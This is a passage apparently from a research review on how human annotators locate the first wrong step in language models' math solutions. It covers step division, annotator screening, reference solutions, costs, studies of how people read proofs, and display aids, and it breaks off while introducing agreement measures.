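Very fine steps cause a different problem, because a step may not contain enough to be right or wrong. If one line reads "the distance from the centre to each focus is" and the next gives a formula, only the two together make a claim. An error can also fall between two steps, as with x + 1/x, where the statement holds for positive numbers but the solution applies it to a negative one. Finer division splits inferences across steps more often, so annotators have more need of a convention about which half to mark.

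Splitting a solution at every line break can create an empty step. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a model correctly calculates that two people caught 19 and 13 sea creatures, or 32 in total, then leaves a blank line before "Final answer: 32". The blank line counted as a step, and an annotator marked it as the first error.

The researchers disagreed with this mark, and the blank line does not meet their definition of a major mistake, because it gives no incorrect information and leaves nothing to undo. The mark still causes a sound solution to be counted as a trace error, which is a right answer reached through a wrong step. If a blank line were marked this way in training data, their labelling rule would make both the blank line and the correct answer after it "incorrect". They picked this solution and four others at random from those with a right answer and a marked error, and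 five is too few to estimate how often this happens. Deleting blank lines before numbering the steps would prevent such marks.

How finely a solution is divided also affects the figures that researchers calculate from the labels. Zheng and colleagues observe that a large proportion of the errors in ProcessBench come early, in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH problems. But the flawed solutions average only 5.3 steps for GSM8K and 6.8 for MATH, so those four steps make up more than half of a typical flawed solution. An error's position relative to the length of the solution would be easier to interpret, though it would still depend on where the steps begin and end.

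In Hard2Verify, where annotators label every step, the share of correct steps depends on how finely each model divides its work. If a proof has four sound steps, a mistake, and one step that relies on the mistake, four of its six steps are correct, or 67%. If the model had split that last step into three, the share would be four out of eight, or 50%. Pandit and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 used the most steps and had the lowest share of them correct. Its poor result is not just an effect of finer steps, because it also produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and that count doesn't depend on how the solutions are divided.

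The number of steps also matters when a PRM ranks solutions by the product of their step probabilities, as in Lightman and colleagues' work. If a PRM gives each step a probability of 0.99, a solution in 5 steps scores 0.95, while the same solution in 15 steps scores 0.86. A well-trained PRM might offset this by giving smaller steps higher probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure it. Liu and colleagues instead use the lowest step score, which would be 0.99 in both cases.

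### Whether finer steps help people find errors

None of the papers discussed here compares how accurately people find errors when the same solutions are divided into short steps, long steps or sections. Zheng and colleagues standardised their steps, and He and colleagues grouped theirs, based on reasonable assumptions about what annotators find easier.

ProcessBench's solutions differ in length, which might seem to offer indirect evidence. The table gives the figures for the flawed solutions the researchers kept, starting with the easiest source of problems.

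| Source of problems | Average number of steps | First three annotators all agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.3 | 66.7% |
| MATH | 6.8 | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 47.8% |

Agreement falls as solutions get longer, but the problems also get harder, and either could be the cause. The last two rows suggest that length is not the whole explanation, because solutions to Omni-MATH problems have slightly fewer steps than those to OlympiadBench problems, but agreement on them is lower. The same is true of the correct solutions from these two sources. Length may still have some effect. However, a solution with more steps usually contains more mathematics, so these figures are weak evidence of what would happen if someone divided the *same* mathematics into more steps.

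BIG-Bench Mistake shows no clear relationship between solution length and agreement either. Among the four tasks that people labelled, agreement was lowest for word sorting, which has the longest solutions at 11.7 steps on average, but next lowest for arithmetic, which has the shortest. Agreement was close to perfect on all four, so any effect of length would be hard to detect.

The experiments that vary how solutions are divided test models. Liu and colleagues used their PRM to guide a Llama-based model as it wrote, and the share of 500 MATH problems it solved rose from 38.8% to 42.0%. With Math-Shepherd, whose steps follow line breaks, the share reached 41.0%. The two PRMs also had different training data, so even this small difference may not come from the step boundaries. Annotators never saw a solution divided in this way, so the result is not evidence about them.

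It would not be hard to test directly whether the size of the steps affects what people notice. Researchers could take solutions whose faulty sentence they know, divide each one finely for some annotators and coarsely for others, and ask everyone to underline the error and give the number of the step containing it. They could then compare the groups by the words underlined. Scoring only the step numbers would favour the group with the larger steps, even if step size made no difference to what people noticed.

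## Choosing annotators and deciding what they see

Uesato and colleagues tested 91 people who wanted to annotate grade-school math solutions, and 70 failed. Each candidate looked for the first major mistake in four solutions and had to get at least three right. The answer key used labels the researchers had agreed on unanimously, so the test left out cases that careful readers might dispute.

The 21 candidates who passed got three or four answers right, and the 70 who failed got at most two. If everyone answered all four questions, the group got between 63 and 224 of 364 answers right, or 17% to 62%. Even 62% is low for clear errors in arithmetic word problems, especially since the candidates probably had a reference solution, as annotators did in the main task.

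Some of the failures may have had little to do with mathematics. A candidate who thought units didn't matter would misidentify the first wrong step in a solution like the one about the leaking boat, and a short explanation might correct that misunderstanding. Uesato and colleagues don't report the candidates' education or how much practice they had before the test, so the result is better evidence about this pool of candidates than about people in general.

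### Testing annotators

Four questions are too few to separate good annotators from lucky ones. If someone marks each solution correctly with probability p, their chance of getting at least three of the four right is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴. Lightman and colleagues used a 30-question test for the second phase of PRM800K, and it required 75% agreement with the researchers' gold labels. The table compares the two tests, treating the longer one as needing 23 correct answers out of 30.

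| Chance of marking a solution correctly | Chance of passing with 3 of 4 | Chance of passing with 23 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 70% | 65% | 28% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

Almost a third of people who are right half the time would pass the shorter test. Almost none of them would pass the longer one, but more than a quarter of people who are right only 70% of the time still would.

Uesato and colleagues later caught some unreliable annotators by collecting duplicate labels for 20% of the training problems and dropping anyone whose agreement rate on these was below 75%. Four of the 21 annotators failed this check. Removing their work reduced the labelled data by 21%, from 675 problems to 530. A careful annotator paired with a careless one would also score badly, so the researchers checked the disagreements by hand. They found that the people they removed had typically made the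 errors.

Lightman and colleagues kept testing annotators throughout the labelling by mixing 10 to 20 control problems into each of the ten rounds. They removed people whose quality fell too far and used the results to write teaching material on common mistakes. For each control problem, the researchers had noted which steps it would be reasonable to reject. This may be more forgiving than requiring one particular step, so a score of 75% on this test isn't directly comparable with three out of four on the other test.

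The remaining studies rely more on qualifications, as the next table shows.

| Study | Annotators | Selection and training | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, for ProcessBench | People with doctoral-level mathematics | Compulsory examination and tutorial | Three annotators had to agree |
| Pandit and colleagues, for Hard2Verify | 52 people recruited through Turing, a data company | Multi-round pilot study | Three rounds of review, plus spot checks |
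| *MathDebugger* | 30 science and engineering graduate students, with 10 reviewers | University entrance mathematics score, core mathematics courses, English reading | Two reviewers per label; exclusion below 90% accuracy |
| *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* | School teachers with 12 years' experience on average | Teaching background, record on the recruitment site, practice problem | Removal of badly formatted error descriptions |

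Qualifications are only indirect evidence that someone can find a first error. The researchers recruited the teachers through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and required an acceptance rate above 98% and at least 500 earlier submissions. This record suggests the teachers were conscientious, but those submissions could have been for unrelated tasks. Their teaching experience is more relevant, but the solutions they marked came from GPT-3.5 simulating a pupil, and real pupils may make different mistakes. For each problem, the researchers sampled 50 solutions from the model and kept the most common wrong one.

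Pandit and colleagues describe their annotators as "PhD-level math experts", but according to the appendix, 35 of the 52 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The other 17 may have been no worse at the task, since many people learn to solve Olympiad problems at school, and a doctorate in another branch of mathematics may not help much with them. Reporting how each group did on proofs with known errors would have been more informative.

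We can learn little about untrained ability from the pass marks. A threshold of 75% sets only a minimum score on one set of questions, and only Uesato and colleagues report how many people fell below theirs. Zheng and colleagues don't give a failure rate for their examination, and *MathDebugger* doesn't report how many people its 90% rule excluded. The labels in the finished datasets come from those who passed, so agreement after screening can be high even if most people are poor at the task, as in the study by Uesato and colleagues. The answers of their 70 rejected candidates would show whether untrained readers miss errors altogether or find them and mark the wrong step.

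### Providing a reference solution

Even annotators with doctoral-level mathematics had trouble with the harder ProcessBench problems. They didn't have to solve the problems, but they told Zheng and colleagues that they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach. This hesitation slowed them down and made their labels worse. The researchers then gave them the reference solution and answer from the original dataset, but told them to keep checking the model's solution step by step. The researchers don't report how much this improved speed or accuracy.

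Annotators may hesitate because some steps are hard to judge. A reader can check a line of algebra without knowing where the argument is going. But if a step claims that it is enough to consider prime numbers, or that a sequence never repeats, the reader may have to find a proof or a counterexample, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

A reference solution can also correct a reader's misreading of the problem. An example in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* asks how many watermelons Carl started with if he sells them for $3 each and goes home with $105 and 18 watermelons. The wrong solution treats the 18 watermelons as sold, for $54, and the remaining $51 as payment for another 17. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader who made the same assumption might accept every step until the answer. The reference solution divides $105 by $3 to get 35 watermelons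 sold, then adds the 18 left over to get 53. A teacher who reads it can see at once that the first calculation in the wrong solution is a mistake, because it multiplies the price by the number of watermelons Carl had left.

Uesato and colleagues and Pandit and colleagues also provided reference solutions. Lightman and colleagues did not, to avoid biasing annotators towards one path to the answer. In the cosine problem from ProcessBench, for example, a reference solution might go from cos 208° to cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°. Another valid solution could first write cos 208° as −cos 28°, which also equals cos 152°. An annotator who compared the two line by line might reject −cos 28° because it isn't in the reference. Pandit and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling annotators that the reference solution was not the only valid approach.

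The annotators for PRM800K saw the final answer because it could help them clear up their own misunderstandings. This is a sensible compromise for problems with a numerical answer. Knowing that the answer is 53 would alert a reader to a mistake about the watermelons without suggesting a method. A final answer would be less useful for an Olympiad proof, because the problem often already states the conclusion.

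In *MathDebugger*, annotators solved each problem before judging the solution, with calculators and reference materials available. They recorded the type of the earliest error, not its step number. Solving the problem first avoids dependence on someone else's method, but an annotator who solves it incorrectly may then reject a correct solution. It is also practical only for problems that annotators can solve. *MathDebugger* uses problems derived from GSM8K and MATH. The same procedure would take far longer on the proofs in Hard2Verify, if annotators could do it at all.

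How much a reference solution helps people is unknown, because these studies didn't have comparable groups label the same solutions with and without one. There is some evidence for language models from *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, which tested them with and without a model-written reference solution. The scores below are for naming the first wrong step directly, on a scale from 0 to 1.

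| Model | Without a reference solution | With a reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.70 |

All three models improved considerably with the reference. When they instead judged one step at a time, the reference helped Llama 3 much less (0.56 to 0.58), and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with it (0.39 to 0.36). These are old models working on grade-school problems, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of how much a reference would help a mathematician reading a proof. But the results suggest that performance could be quite different with and without a reference.

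### Knowing that the answer is wrong

Knowing the correct final answer can help an annotator locate an error as well as suspect one. In the 20! solution, the model's answer is too large by a factor of 8, or 2³, so the 2⁹ in its last line should be 2⁶. The 9 first appears in step 2, which contains the false factorisation. An annotator who knows the answer can therefore find this error by working backwards, without reading the ten lines about 20!, but would still need to check steps 0 and 1 for an earlier one.

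A wrong answer guarantees that the solution contains an error, so the annotator only has to locate it. The teachers in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* were in this position for every wrong solution they marked. So were most of the annotators in the second phase of PRM800K, because Lightman and colleagues selected solutions with wrong answers that their best PRM rated highly. They expected to learn more from these solutions, since the PRM's rating had to be wrong for at least one step in each.

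In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues selected 1,700 solutions with wrong final answers and 1,700 with right ones. Annotators found errors in 521 of the solutions with right answers, making 2,221 flawed solutions in total. Comparing the final answer with the reference answer would therefore have revealed that 77% of the flawed solutions contained an error.

Knowing that a solution's final answer is wrong could help people find many more errors. Suppose a reader has an 80% chance of noticing an error each time they read a solution. Without this knowledge, they would pass 20 out of 100 flawed solutions as correct. If they knew that all the answers were wrong, they could reread those 20 and find another 16 errors, leaving only 4. The real gain would probably be smaller, because an error that someone misses once is likely to be hard to see the second time too.

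Knowing that a solution contains a mistake can also lead annotators to produce false labels. An annotator who has read the solution twice without finding the mistake may settle for a step that looks doubtful. If that step is sound, nothing in the data distinguishes the false label from a correct one.

Annotators may check a solution less carefully when they know its final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues found that annotators agreed less about solutions with right answers, and suggested that the errors in them were subtler. That is plausible, but the annotators could also see from a reference solution that the answer was right, so some may have been less thorough. The study can't separate these explanations.

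Researchers can also use the final answer to catch some missed errors. Zheng and colleagues discarded any solution that had a wrong answer but no marked error, and *LSR-Ben* applies the same rule. This removed fewer than 1% of solutions in ProcessBench, mostly from Olympiad-level problems. But the check can't reveal a missed error in a solution with a right answer, or show whether annotators marked the first wrong step in a solution with a wrong answer.

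Most published figures on how well people find first errors therefore describe people who have the answer, and often a full solution. Somebody checking a proposed solution to an unsolved problem has neither. They would probably be slower and miss more errors, but these studies give no basis for estimating by how much.

Hard2Verify comes closest to that situation, because 78.5% of its solutions are to open-ended problems. A proof of a given statement usually has no wrong final answer that would reveal an error. Even so, the annotators had official solutions, which show that the statement is true and how to handle the difficulties of at least one approach. They could also use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models. Pandit and colleagues don't report how often they consulted language models, so it isn't clear how far the labels reflect unaided human judgement.

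To test what annotators should see, researchers could take solutions with known first errors and randomly give annotators the full reference solution, the final answer, or neither. They would need to include some solutions with right answers but faulty steps, since knowing the answer could make people worse at finding those errors.

### Time and money

Labelling difficult proofs carefully is slow. The Hard2Verify annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade a response and 63 minutes to review it, and the longest response took up to four hours. The table applies these averages to all 200 responses and 1,860 steps.

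| Work | Total | Per response | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotation | 300 hours | 90 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| Review | 210 hours | 63 minutes | 6.8 minutes |
| Both | 510 hours | 153 minutes | 16.5 minutes |

The total matches Pandit and colleagues' figure of more than 500 hours, so the 63 minutes must cover all three rounds of review. That is about 21 minutes a round, less than a quarter of the time the first annotator took. Reviewers can hardly have worked through every proof afresh in that time, so they probably concentrated on whether the existing labels were reasonable. Checking labels this way is good for catching bad objections but less reliable for finding errors the first annotator overlooked.

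PRM800K could be much larger than Hard2Verify because its steps were much quicker to judge. At the PRM800K guideline of 30 seconds a step, 800,000 labels would take about 6,700 hours, compared with about 220,000 hours at Hard2Verify's rate. The review rounds account for some of the difference, but even the first annotation in Hard2Verify took almost 20 times as long per step as the PRM800K guideline allowed.

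Quality control requires collecting more labels than are used for training. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels and kept about 800,000 for training. The quarter or so they removed came from quality-control questions, which they used to monitor the annotators, and from tasks that annotators couldn't complete.

The extra work in ProcessBench came from having several experts read each solution. Three read it at first, and the researchers added up to two more if those three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of the five experts gave the same answer. The published agreement rates imply roughly 11,900 readings for the 3,400 solutions they kept. If each discarded solution had five readings, that adds about 7,300, for a total of around 19,000. This works out to between five and six expert readings for every label in the finished benchmark.

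Few of the studies report what annotation cost. The annotation for *MathDebugger* took two months and cost about $50,000. It covered 4,000 questions and 2,000 answers, an average of about $8.30 an item, including the reviewers' work. The teachers in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* earned at least $20 an hour. At $20 an hour, the 510 hours for Hard2Verify would have cost $10,200, or $51 a response, and people who can check Olympiad proofs may well charge more.

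## How people check a solution, and what layout and time change

Error-location datasets record which step an annotator marked, but not how the annotator read the solution. Researchers in mathematics education have studied how people read arguments, usually by asking them whether a short argument proves a theorem, a task called proof validation. Readers give one verdict on the whole argument, so this is a detection task, but interviews and eye-tracking also show which lines they question and which they pass over.

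### What students notice

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight US undergraduates taking an introductory proof course and asked them to judge four short arguments that earlier students had submitted in a take-home test. Each argument was meant to prove that, for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3 then so is n. The undergraduates did not have to name the first wrong step, but the researchers' line-by-line analysis shows where it is. In the table, each sentence is one step, and numbering starts from 0.

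| Argument | What it does | Is it a proof? | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Treats odd and even n² separately, and writes n² = (3n + 1)² in the odd case | No | 1, the equation for the odd case |
| b | Supposes n is not a multiple of 3, and shows that n² isn't either | Yes | None (−1) |
| c | Writes n² = 3x, rewrites it as n × n = 3x, and concludes that 3 divides n | No | 3, the conclusion, which has no reason behind it |
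| d | Supposes n² is a multiple of 3, then writes n = 3m | No | 1, which assumes what the argument should prove |

Each of the eight students first tried to prove the theorem, and two succeeded. They then judged the four arguments one at a time while thinking aloud, and afterwards reread all four together, giving 32 judgements at each stage. The interviewer asked questions and explained some conventions of proof writing, but never said whether an argument was valid.

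| Stage | Correct | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of first reading | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| End of first reading | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| Start of second reading | 23 | 7 | 2 |
| End of second reading | 26 | 6 | 0 |

Selden and Selden describe the students' initial score of 15 out of 32 (47%) as about what chance would produce. That is a little harsh, because nine of the other answers were "unsure", so 15 of the students' 23 definite answers were right. After an hour of discussion their score rose to 26, but they would have scored 24 by rejecting every argument, since three of the four were invalid.

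Most of the mistakes the students pointed out were in notation and calculation. Five students objected to equations such as n² = 9n² in argument a, and four noticed that 3n + 1 is not a general way to write an odd number. Few commented on whether an argument as a whole established the theorem. Students had the most trouble at first with argument d, which two rejected and four accepted. It proves that if n is a multiple of 3 then so is n², which is the converse of the theorem. Its equations are correct assuming n = 3m, and one student called it the easiest of the four arguments to understand.

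This surface checking would do less harm in first-error annotation than it did in this study. Most of the students spent a long time on the faulty equation in argument a. This did not help them judge the proof, because the rest of the odd case does not use the equation and only repeats its own assumption. But an annotator looking for the first error would be right to mark that equation and could stop there. In arguments c and d the first error is an inference, and a reader who only checks the algebra has no reason to stop at it. So if annotators read as these students did, their labels should be more accurate for false equations than for unjustified conclusions.

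One student missed such an error when she first read argument d aloud, and thought the argument was a proof. After some questions about the wording, she noticed that the last line was about m instead of n, thought in silence for 30 seconds, and decided it was not a proof. This was a real fault, but not the first one. She went back to the second sentence only when the interviewer asked where m had come from, and then saw that the author should have written n² = 3m. If she had stopped before that question, her verdict would still have been right, but as a first-error annotator she would have given the wrong index.

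Having proved the theorem helped two students recognise that argument d proves the converse, which no other student did. But one of them also wrongly thought that argument a assumed its conclusion, as her own first attempt had. Asking annotators to solve a problem before they judge a solution, as *MathDebugger* does, may therefore lead some of them to look for their own mistakes in it.

### Testing the inference between lines

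In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight mathematicians at a regional US university to think aloud as they each read the same four arguments, then up to four harder ones in number theory. None of the mathematicians did research in number theory. Three of the harder arguments were valid, including two from a mathematics journal, and Weber wrote the fourth to be invalid. Across all the readings, he counted 225 occasions on which a mathematician read a claim that could be right or wrong.

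| Response to the claim | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Accepted at once, without comment | 122 |
| Accepted after working out why it holds | 77 |
| Rejected | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

In 15 of the 77 cases where the mathematician had to work out the claim, they built what amounted to a small proof. They used an informal reason in another 33 cases and examples in 19. The remaining ten explanations did not fit a category.

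The examples were usually well chosen. One mathematician had to check that a number which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 cannot be a perfect square. He squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, saw only remainders of 1 and 0, tried 24 as well, and accepted the claim. But two claims were accepted after a single example. One was that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8, for every even a. The mathematician tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. The claim is true, but a = 2 also fits the false claim that 3ᵃ + 1 is a multiple of 10 for every even a, which fails at a = 4, where the sum is 82.

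Weber suggests that the mathematicians may have wanted a high degree of confidence in such cases, not certainty. This is a reasonable way to read a journal article, but it is riskier in annotation, where the annotator is supposed to find even a single false step that looks plausible.

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at a British university. Everyone read six proofs on a screen, including Selden and Selden's four, with nobody watching and no time limit. After each proof they chose "valid" or "invalid" and rated their confidence.

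The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time, but the undergraduates spent 55% of it looking at formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups looked at the formulae for about the same length of time, but the mathematicians spent longer on the surrounding words, which contain most of the logic. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often, 79 times per proof compared with 53 for the undergraduates, and nearly all the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

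Inglis and Alcock explain this by saying that the mathematicians were looking for warrants. A warrant is the reason one line follows from another, and authors often leave it out. In argument c, for instance, the step from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n" depends on the unstated fact that a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors.

They tested this on a nine-line proof about prime numbers. They sorted the eight transitions between its lines into six that needed a warrant and two that did not, such as a move to a new definition. They counted how often each reader looked from a line back to the previous one and forward again. The mathematicians made 14.9 more of these movements at the transitions that needed a warrant than at the others, while the undergraduates made 5.0 more. However, because three times as many transitions needed a warrant as did not, readers who looked back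 equally often at every transition would also show a difference, and it would be larger the more often they looked back. The result is consistent with mathematicians searching for warrants, but they may simply have reread more.

The nine-line proof resembles the material in error-location benchmarks because its logic is sound apart from one false line. Line 5 states that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also does. A reader who tries 5, 13 and 17 will find that this holds, since each is itself such a prime, but it fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians judged the proof invalid, but only 55% of the undergraduates did.

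Even 55% may overstate how many undergraduates found the false line, because people can reject a proof for a bad reason. Weber describes an earlier study with Alcock in which 13 undergraduates judged a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six (46%) rejected it, but only two (15%) did so for legitimate mathematical reasons. Knowing what was wrong is closer to what locating an error requires. The sample is tiny, but if the gap is typically this large, detection scores are a poor guide to how well untrained readers locate errors.

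### What people say about their own checking

The students told Selden and Selden that they went through proofs step by step, made sure everything had support, and read them more than once. Several said they would try an example, but few did so during the interviews.

Mathematicians' descriptions of how they read are also hard to confirm. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) distinguishes two ways of reading, which Inglis and Alcock call zooming in (filling the gaps between successive lines) and zooming out (checking how the larger parts of an argument fit together). Several mathematicians Weber interviewed said they began by glancing through the whole proof. Eye-movement recordings did not support this. On average, the mathematicians who were recorded first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time. One of them said afterwards that she usually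 scanned a proof before reading it closely, but her recording showed otherwise.

Mathematicians still pay attention to structure. Seven of the eight in Weber's study worked out what kind of proof they were reading before they checked individual claims, and one rejected argument d as soon as he saw that it assumed its conclusion. A reader can often identify the kind of proof from the first line or two. "Suppose to the contrary", for example, signals a proof by contradiction. The proofs in both studies were also short, so skimming ahead would have helped little. Mathematicians may well read a solution of several pages differently.

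Reading in order suits the search for a first error, since the annotator has to approve every earlier step anyway. People who run annotation projects can't rely on a questionnaire to find out whether annotators checked every step. An annotator may sincerely report doing so after accepting half of the steps at a glance, as Weber's mathematicians did.

### When mathematicians give different verdicts

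Selden and Selden assumed that mathematicians would agree about arguments as simple as theirs. Weber's eight mathematicians mostly did agree, except on argument c. Five rejected it, two accepted it and one gave no verdict. All eight saw the gap and knew which fact about primes would fill it, but they didn't know whether the student was entitled to use that fact without proof.

Inglis and Alcock found more disagreement. Five of their 12 mathematicians rejected argument b, which Selden and Selden consider a proof. One of the five said it had the ingredients but in the wrong order. The group also split evenly over an argument involving the number e. One mathematician worried that the argument might depend on how its author defined the exponential function and the logarithm, and another objected to how much calculus it assumed.

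A larger study suggests that such disagreements do not come mainly from oversights. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus and found that they disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the argument a reason others had given for rejecting it. Most still accepted it, although someone who had overlooked a mistake should have changed their verdict.

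Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about two unusual arguments, one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they knew that others might not share their views on these. The calculus argument in the 2013 study may have been unusually divisive, and a single argument can't show how common such cases are.

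In first-error annotation, this kind of disagreement is most likely over a step that is true but leaves something out. The labelling rule can settle some of these cases in advance, as the PRM800K instructions do for steps that need pencil and paper. An annotator's assumptions about the author may also matter. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's, and four said they were quicker to treat an odd-looking claim as a mistake if a student had made it. It is not obvious how annotators view a language model, but one who sees it as a weak student will probably mark more steps wrong than one who sees it as an expert.

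### Time

The time people need depends heavily on the mathematics. Readers in the eye-tracking study had no time limit. Dividing their time on formulae by its share of the total gives an estimated viewing time per proof of a little over two minutes for the mathematicians and a little under two for the undergraduates. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians finished all four elementary arguments in less than ten minutes, even while thinking aloud. On the harder arguments, five of the eight had time for only two in 45 minutes.

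Even then, four of the eight could not determine whether one claim in a published proof was justified, and three of those four gave no verdict on the proof. A first-error annotator in this position would have to either accept a claim they had not verified or mark a correct one as the first error.

Extra time does not guarantee a better answer. One of Selden and Selden's students spent 15 minutes on argument a, then decided that it was a proof apart from a minor problem with notation. His classmates improved as they reread the arguments, but the interviewer was questioning them throughout and eventually stopped accepting "unsure" as an answer. The rise from 15 to 26 correct judgements therefore combines the effects of time, questions and having to choose. Selden and Selden attribute most of the improvement to the conversation. An interviewer's question sends the reader back to a particular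 line, which extra time alone would not do.

Experiments in which people check language models' solutions often impose time limits. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives people three minutes to decide whether the proposed answer to a mathematics problem is correct, with or without an explanation. *HoT* (2025), discussed below, allowed two minutes. These limits are probably generous for a grade-school problem, and they resemble the conditions under which people check a chatbot's answer. They would be far too short for the Olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify, where a first annotation took 90 minutes on average.

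The way a solution is written also matters more under a time limit, because the reader has less time to reconstruct what the author left out. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) studied people judging grade-school solutions under a time limit. It describes a tension between performance and legibility, in which a model can get better at mathematics while its solutions get harder to check. If so, annotators could become less accurate as the models that write the solutions improve, even if the problems stay equally difficult. Legibility in this sense concerns whether people can tell a right solution from a wrong one, so it bears more directly on detecting an error than on locating it.

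### Layout and highlighting

An argument's appearance can affect people's verdicts even when it has nothing to do with the mathematics. Weber cites work by Martin and Harel in which prospective primary school teachers accepted flawed arguments in the traditional two-column school format but rejected valid proofs written as paragraphs. Inglis and Alcock cite a study by Healy and Hoyles in which school pupils expected algebraic arguments to get the best marks from their teachers, even when the algebra was nonsense. Professional annotators should be less easily impressed than these pupils and trainees, although the solutions they read also have neat steps and well-formatted algebra.

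Because undergraduates spend so much of their time on formulae, Inglis and Alcock suggest writing proofs with fewer symbols, such as "3 is a divisor of n²" instead of "3 | n²". They hypothesise that this would turn readers' attention towards the logic. A study by Österholm gives the idea some support, since undergraduates understood an introduction to group theory better when it was entirely in words than when it mixed words and symbols. But understanding a text is different from finding a mistake in it, and long calculations would be very hard to check in words.

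They also suggest training people to ask whether each line needs a warrant, what that warrant might be, and whether it holds. The idea comes from research on self-explanation, in which students explain a text to themselves as they read. In one study they cite, a short training package raised scores on a comprehension test by 30%. The same package might help annotators, and it would be easy to add to the tutorials annotation projects already run.

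*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) turned a model's ordinary step-by-step text into three interactive displays, one that keeps the chain of steps, one that resembles a program and one that draws the reasoning as a graph. In an experiment with 125 participants, the displays significantly improved performance. Participants liked the graph best because it made the model's reasoning easiest to follow.

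The improvement is encouraging, but it can't be attributed to layout alone, because the displays are also interactive, unlike ordinary text. The preference for the graph is weaker evidence. Selden and Selden's student found argument d the easiest to understand, and it was the wrong argument. A display that makes reasoning easy to follow might similarly mislead a reader who takes the feeling of understanding as a sign that the reasoning is right.

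Highlighting shows this danger more clearly. In *HoT* ("highlighted chain of thought"), a model highlights the facts it takes from the question and the places in its answer that rely on them. Each of 63 students judged whether the final answers in ten responses were correct, seeing either only highlighted responses or only plain ones. The questions included grade-school mathematics. Students with highlights took 47 seconds on average, nearly 25% less than those without, but the highlights also tended to make people believe that an answer was right.

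This bias toward accepting solutions helps people when the solution is correct but hurts them when it is wrong. Suppose people judge 100 solutions, half of them wrong, and accept 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. They accept 40 correct solutions and reject 35 wrong ones, so they judge 75 correctly. If highlights raise both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, people accept 45 correct solutions and reject 30 wrong ones, so they still judge 75 correctly.

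| Out of 100 solutions | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 35 | 30 |
| Correct judgements in total | 75 | 75 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 15 | 20 |

With highlights, people work faster and are equally accurate overall, but they miss a third more of the errors. That would hurt an annotation project, whose purpose is to find errors. This is why flawed and correct solutions need separate scores, as in ProcessBench. The students judged only the final answer, so the experiment does not show whether highlights help anyone find the first wrong step. Highlights might help when the error is a misreading of the question, because the reader can compare the highlighted fact with its source. They seem less likely to help with a calculation error in the middle of a solution.

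### Marks supplied by a model

Some displays also mark where the errors are. ReasonDiag, the interface in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), shows each step of a model's reasoning as a small circle on a line. It colors the wrong steps red and draws red arcs to the later steps they affect. Clicking a red step opens an explanation of the error.

Such a display changes the task from finding an error to checking someone else's claim about one. If the claim is right, this should save a lot of time, especially in long solutions. The arcs could also help an annotator distinguish an original mistake from an error carried forward. But readers may check the steps that are not red less carefully, and they may reject a sound step because it is wrongly marked. *HoT* cites a study by Ramírez and colleagues in which good highlights saved people time and effort in a classification task, while poor ones made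 them less accurate. That task was not mathematical, but a confident written critique of a sound step could plausibly mislead readers at least as much as a misplaced highlight.

This kind of help is more likely to cause errors in location than in detection. In the 20! solution from PRM800K, for example, a model might miss the false factorisation in step 2 and put its red mark on step 14, which gives the lowest power of 2 as 9. A reader who checks step 14 against the correct answer, 2⁶ × 5⁴, will find that the 9 is wrong and may well confirm the mark. If so, they will have correctly detected that the solution is flawed but placed the first error 12 steps too late.

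## Measuring agreement and settling disagreements

Researchers rarely have independent proof of where a solution first goes wrong, so they usually check labels by asking a second person to read the same solution. If the two readers give the same answer, that is some evidence that the label is right, but its strength depends on how likely they were to match by chance and on what the researchers did with the solutions where they differed.

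### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement, p_o, is the share of solutions on which two annotators give the same answer. For first-error labels, they must name the same step or both answer −1.

Cohen's kappa adjusts this for p_e, the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

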